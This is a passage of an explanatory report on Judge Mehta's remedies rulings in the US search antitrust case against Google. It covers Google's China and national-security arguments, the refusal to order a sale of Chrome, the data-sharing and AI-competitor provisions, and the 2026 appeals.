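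The 3% is nearly useless as a measure of a race between countries. The list has one Chinese service and omits the chatbots of Baidu, Tencent and other companies that serve users in China. It also misses people who use DeepSeek's models elsewhere, because anyone can download them and run them on other computers. A count of queries doesn't measure the quality of a country's models, its supply of advanced chips or its research, and a Chinese laboratory could take the technical lead while Americans went on using ChatGPT. A single day's figures also cannot show whether DeepSeek's share was rising or falling, or how any of the proposed remedies would affect it.

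### What reached the judge

Very little of Google's public argument about China appears in the main court documents. Google's (2025) opening slides, presented a day after its post about DeepSeek and the race with China, illustrated competition in generative AI with four American products (ChatGPT, Meta AI, Grok and Microsoft's Copilot). The slides also listed national security, beside user privacy, among the harms from selling Chrome.

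*Defendant's Proposed Conclusions of Law* (2025), Google's main legal brief after the hearing, shows the same change of emphasis. China, national security and American leadership do not appear in its headings. Google argued there that the AI provisions did not fit the conduct Mehta had condemned and would "stifle innovation and chill competition." A judge in an antitrust case can use both arguments. Mehta had to decide how to restore competition in two US markets. Damage to innovation was clearly relevant to that decision, while America's standing against China had no obvious place in it, so innovation was the part of the leadership argument that Google could most easily bring into court.

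Google did raise national security before Mehta, as a claim about cybersecurity. It argued that it was especially able to protect Chrome and its users' data. The plaintiffs responded in about three pages of their post-trial brief, without mentioning China. They complained that Google had raised the issue only "at the eleventh hour," although Bloomberg reported that Google's representatives had brought up national security with the department in February.

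The plaintiffs first replied that the executive branch decides what threatens national security and that courts usually defer to it. Pichai and Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, had conceded that they did not speak for the government on this subject. Under the revised proposal, the United States would assess the security risks of any buyer for Chrome and any company receiving Google's data. This requirement largely addressed the warning about unknown foreign recipients, provided the government did the vetting well, but it did not settle whether Chrome would be as safe under a new owner.

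On that question, the plaintiffs relied on Google's own witnesses. Adkins said Google relied on 30 to 40 outside vendors for cybersecurity and used close to 19,000 outside open-source software packages. In a 2024 benchmark, Google's security score was within three points of the scores of Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Pichai agreed that other American companies could run a browser and protect data, but maintained that none could protect Chrome as well as Google because none had shown the same commitment to it. Adkins also testified that Google had suffered fewer breaches than others. OpenAI, Perplexity and Yahoo had expressed interest in buying Chrome, so it could have remained American-owned after a sale.

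The Department of Justice also compared Google's warning to AT&T's argument, made during the Cold War technology race with the Soviet Union, that its breakup would harm national security. The Defense Department had supported AT&T. The plaintiffs wrote that the breakup instead released innovation that helped lay the foundation for the internet. They added that no one else supported Google's security claims. The history shows that a dominant company can be wrong about this kind of danger even when the military agrees with it. The history is weaker evidence about Chrome, which needs continual security updates.

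## Judge Mehta's decisions and the appeals

On September 2, 2025, Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued his 230-page opinion on remedies. He let Google keep Chrome, for reasons unrelated to China. AI weighed heavily in his decision, mainly because he saw it as the first serious threat to Google's search business in more than a decade. It led him to extend some remedies to chatbots and to be more cautious about others.

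### What Mehta ordered and refused

Mehta wrote that judges should approach remedies with "a healthy dose of humility" and that predicting the future was "not exactly a judge's forte." He adopted Google's proposed limits on its contracts, tightened them, and added parts of the plaintiffs' plan. Several additions benefit Qualified Competitors, which are rivals that meet security and business conditions.

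| Issue | Decision | Terms or main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive contracts | Banned | Covers Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app; no payment may depend on placement for more than a year |
| Sale of Chrome | Refused | Weak causal link, poor fit with the violation, risk to the product |
| Possible later sale of Android | Refused | No evidence that a sale was feasible or would help competition |
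| Ban on payments for placement | Refused for now | Risk of harm to phone makers, carriers, browser developers and consumers |
| Search index data | Ordered in part | One snapshot per Qualified Competitor, at marginal cost |
| Data on users' searches and clicks | Ordered in part | At least two releases, with privacy protections and a cap |
| Search results and text ads for rivals | Ordered in part | Largely ordinary commercial terms; five years for search results |
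| Data on ads | Refused | Too broad, with little evidence of benefit |
| Choice screens | Refused | No proof that they improve competition |
| Publishers' control over AI uses of their content | Refused | No publisher testified, and the violation concerned distributors |
| Notice of AI investments | Refused | No connection to the violation |
| Technical Committee | Ordered | Five members, to assist the plaintiffs and the court |

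The judgment lasts six years. Google had wanted three years and the plaintiffs ten. Mehta expected the first year to be spent setting up the committee, the rules for recipients and the privacy protections.

### Why Google kept Chrome

The plaintiffs had a legal basis for seeking the sale of Chrome. Google had not broken the law by owning Chrome or making its own search engine the default there, but the Supreme Court has sometimes approved the sale of lawfully acquired assets that helped a company carry out a violation. Mehta accepted that the Chrome default, which accounted for 20% of US searches, contributed to Google's dominance.

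Tasneem Chipty, the plaintiffs' economist, estimated that a sale would shift 7% of the market from Google to its rivals. Mehta cited this as a reason to consider the sale less radical than the proposed breakup of Microsoft, since Google would remain dominant at least in the short term. But such a modest gain also made the disruption from a sale harder to justify.

He then applied a test from the Microsoft case. Before ordering a structural remedy, a court in Washington needs a "clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Mehta thought the evidence supported a strong inference that Google's contracts had helped preserve its monopoly. But its search quality, steady innovation and brand had also helped, and after two trials he could not attribute enough of its dominance to the contracts to justify a sale.

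This test is difficult to meet in search. Mehta acknowledged that Google's lawful strengths came partly from its unlawful contracts, because default placement brought in queries that improved its search engine. The longer such a violation lasts, the harder it is to separate its effects from those of the company's lawful strengths.

The proposed sale of Chrome also fit the violation poorly. Mehta's 2024 findings concerned control of the browser's default search engine, while the plaintiffs wanted Google to give up the whole browser. More than 80% of Chrome's monthly users were outside the United States, the only country covered by the case, and the plaintiffs did not argue that Google could sell just the American part. They also had not shown that the other remedies would fail without a sale.

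Finally, Mehta expected a sale of Chrome to be "incredibly messy and highly risky." Chrome relies on Google for account sign-in, data storage, cybersecurity, automatic updates and warnings about dangerous sites. He doubted that a buyer could recreate these services or obtain them from Google without making the product worse. Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome, had testified that the browser would become worse and less secure if it were separated from Google. Google's security argument therefore had some influence, but Mehta treated the danger as a harm to Chrome's users and did not discuss any effect on national security.

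### AI as a rival to search

Google argued that AI products were outside the markets in which it had broken the law, so the remedies should not cover them. Mehta again drew on the Microsoft case, where the court had extended remedies to newer technologies if they could work like the products Microsoft had suppressed and had a reasonable chance of weakening Microsoft's hold on the market. He thought chatbots met that standard because they, like search engines, answer questions on a very wide range of subjects.

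Some of the best evidence came from Eddy Cue, the head of Apple's services business, whom Google had called as a witness. He testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. He did not believe existing search engines could displace Google, but thought companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity might if they built better search indexes.

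In his survey of AI companies, Mehta described DeepSeek as a Chinese company whose chatbot had grown explosively, and listed it with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity, xAI and DuckDuckGo. He treated DeepSeek as evidence that newcomers could enter the market quickly. He also noted that Perplexity had built products on a model DeepSeek had released publicly. A Chinese developer had therefore helped an American company compete with Google, which does not fit easily with the idea of an AI race between the United States and China.

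The strength of these rivals also helped Google. Mehta saw good reasons for banning its payments to distributors, which exceeded $26 billion in 2021. But he expected many distributors to keep Google as the default because it was the best search engine. A ban could therefore leave Google with the same traffic and billions of dollars more. Mozilla feared that losing the money could put its Firefox browser out of business.

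Mehta said the growth of AI made it "more palatable" to let the payments continue. Investors had once avoided search, but companies developing AI products that threatened search were now raising enormous sums. He hoped these companies could compete for distribution if they built better products, and he wanted to be cautious about disadvantaging Google in AI. Mehta said he would reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover.

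Mehta was similarly cautious about "self-preferencing," or favoring one's own products. The plaintiffs wanted to stop Google from using Chrome and Android to promote Gemini. Mehta replied that Meta offered its AI through Instagram and WhatsApp, Microsoft through its browser and Bing, and xAI through the social network X. He refused to "hobble Google's competitiveness" by forbidding it to do what its rivals did.

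These two decisions came closest to accepting Google's public argument about AI leadership. But every rival Mehta named in that comparison was American, and he was concerned with keeping the AI market competitive. He did not find that the United States would fall behind if Google did.

### Would data sharing reduce investment?

Google's claim that the remedies would chill innovation received more attention. Kevin Murphy, an economist testifying for Google, supported the claim and added that rivals would have less reason to develop their own technology. Chipty accepted that rivals might free ride on Google's work, but thought they would still need to offer something different to attract users, and that this competition would keep Google innovating.

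Mehta mostly agreed with Chipty. He wrote that the "GenAI arms race" would force Google to continue investing billions just to keep up. Murphy had treated the incentives in search and AI separately, but Mehta thought the two were now too closely connected for that. Google needed good search technology to supply its AI products with current facts, and it was adding more AI to search.

Even so, Mehta limited the sharing to protect incentives. Google must provide identifiers and addresses for the web pages in its index, the dates it first saw and last visited them, spam scores and a few other details. It does not have to provide the page contents or its main measures of quality and popularity, so rivals must still visit the pages and build their own indexes. Google had once given Yahoo Japan comparable data under a commercial agreement.

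The data on searches and clicks is more sensitive. Experts for both sides agreed that it could reveal users' identities without further protection, and that suitable techniques could prevent this. But those techniques make the data less useful. When Google shared search data under European rules, its privacy filters removed 99% of queries. The Technical Committee will have to recommend safeguards that protect users but keep the data useful to rivals.

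Brave, a small American company that runs its own search engine, made one of the strongest arguments about incentives. It warned that if Google had to sell its results at marginal cost, new companies could put their own names on them. Brave also sells search results and could not have matched that price. Mehta therefore allowed Google to charge commercial rates. He also capped a recipient's use of Google at 40% of its queries in the first year, and at a declining share after that. These terms answer much of the free-riding objection to syndication.

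Mehta also refused to make Google share data used to train its Gemini models. The plaintiffs had not proved that Google's advantage in search made its AI answers better than its competitors'. Google had considered using records of searches and clicks in Gemini's initial training but decided the benefit did not justify it, and witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies did not use such data at that stage either. This evidence weakens the claim that sharing search records would help a foreign developer catch up in basic AI models. The records could still help a chatbot find and rank current information.

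Google's spending on AI since the judgment is a poor test of its forecast, which was about a much harsher order that would have forced it to sell Chrome and disclose more of its search technology. If its spending keeps rising, Mehta may have been right about the arms race, or his limits on the remedies may have prevented the harm Google predicted. A fall would also be hard to interpret, because chip costs, demand for AI and advertising profits all affect what Google spends.

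### Why the notice rule for AI deals failed

The notice rule that had replaced the forced sale of AI stakes would have given the plaintiffs 30 days' warning of a deal, including deals with companies that controlled a generative AI product. Federal merger law already requires notice of many large acquisitions, with a minimum deal value of $126.4 million in 2025, but the proposal would also have covered smaller deals.

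The plaintiffs said they needed the notice rule to stop Google from using deals to get around the judgment. Mehta rejected it because he had not found that Google used any acquisition or joint venture to break the law. The court in the Microsoft case had refused a broader reporting rule for much the same reason. Judges cannot use a remedy to police every possible future antitrust violation. Mehta therefore did not need to decide whether the notice rule would discourage investment, as Anthropic had feared.

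### The national security condition

The plaintiffs' March 2025 proposal required a Qualified Competitor to meet data security standards, accept regular audits, show a plan to invest and compete, and pose no risk to US national security. Mehta kept these conditions and changed the definition to make clear that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could qualify.

The condition does not name China or exclude foreign-owned companies. A company can count as a competitor if it provides a generative AI product in the United States, so DeepSeek could apparently apply. Approval would depend largely on whether the reviewers saw a security risk.

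Google and the plaintiffs both accepted the national security condition, but they disagreed about how often to review recipients and who should do it. Google wanted every recipient to prove each year that it still qualified. The plaintiffs called this "unnecessary red tape" and preferred audits when they had suspicions. Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia settled both questions in the final judgment he entered on December 5, 2025. He sided with Google on annual reviews because an audit might find misuse only after it had caused damage. He expected established competitors such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble with the annual review.

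Google wanted the court to decide whether an applicant posed a security risk. Mehta left enforcement to the plaintiffs, with the Technical Committee advising them. This fits the Justice Department's earlier position that national security is a matter for the executive branch.

The December opinion also narrowed the definition of a generative AI product. The plaintiffs' version covered any product that used the technology, which Mehta said would include functions in Google Photos and Gmail. He limited it to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. This resolved much of the drafting problem Castro had identified a year earlier.

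### Criticism and the appeals

Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argued that the remedies did not match the severity of Google's offenses. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. He also criticized another judge's refusal, made public in September 2026, to break up Google's advertising technology business. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counted that ruling as federal enforcers' third failure in three attempts to break up a major technology company.

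Mehta answered this kind of criticism by saying that a remedy has to fit what the plaintiffs proved, however serious the violation. That is persuasive on Chrome, where the plaintiffs themselves estimated that the benefit would be small. It is less persuasive on payments, because Mehta agreed that they had helped freeze the market and conceded that Google could still outbid its rivals. He hoped that AI companies would change this, but Nick Turley of OpenAI testified that his company could not outspend Google for distribution.

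Both sides appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In July 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to uphold the monopoly ruling but reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reported a similar request from the states, who warned that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct."

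Google challenged the monopoly ruling itself. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported Google's central argument in October, that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." This argument concerns what conduct is illegal and does not depend on AI or China. If the appeals court accepts it, all the remedies lose their legal basis, and Google will not need to show that any of them would hurt American technology.

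The two sides also disagreed over how to carry out the judgment, with Google telling the district court that the Justice Department and the states were demanding measures that went beyond Mehta's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The department and Google agreed that the appeals should move quickly and jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.
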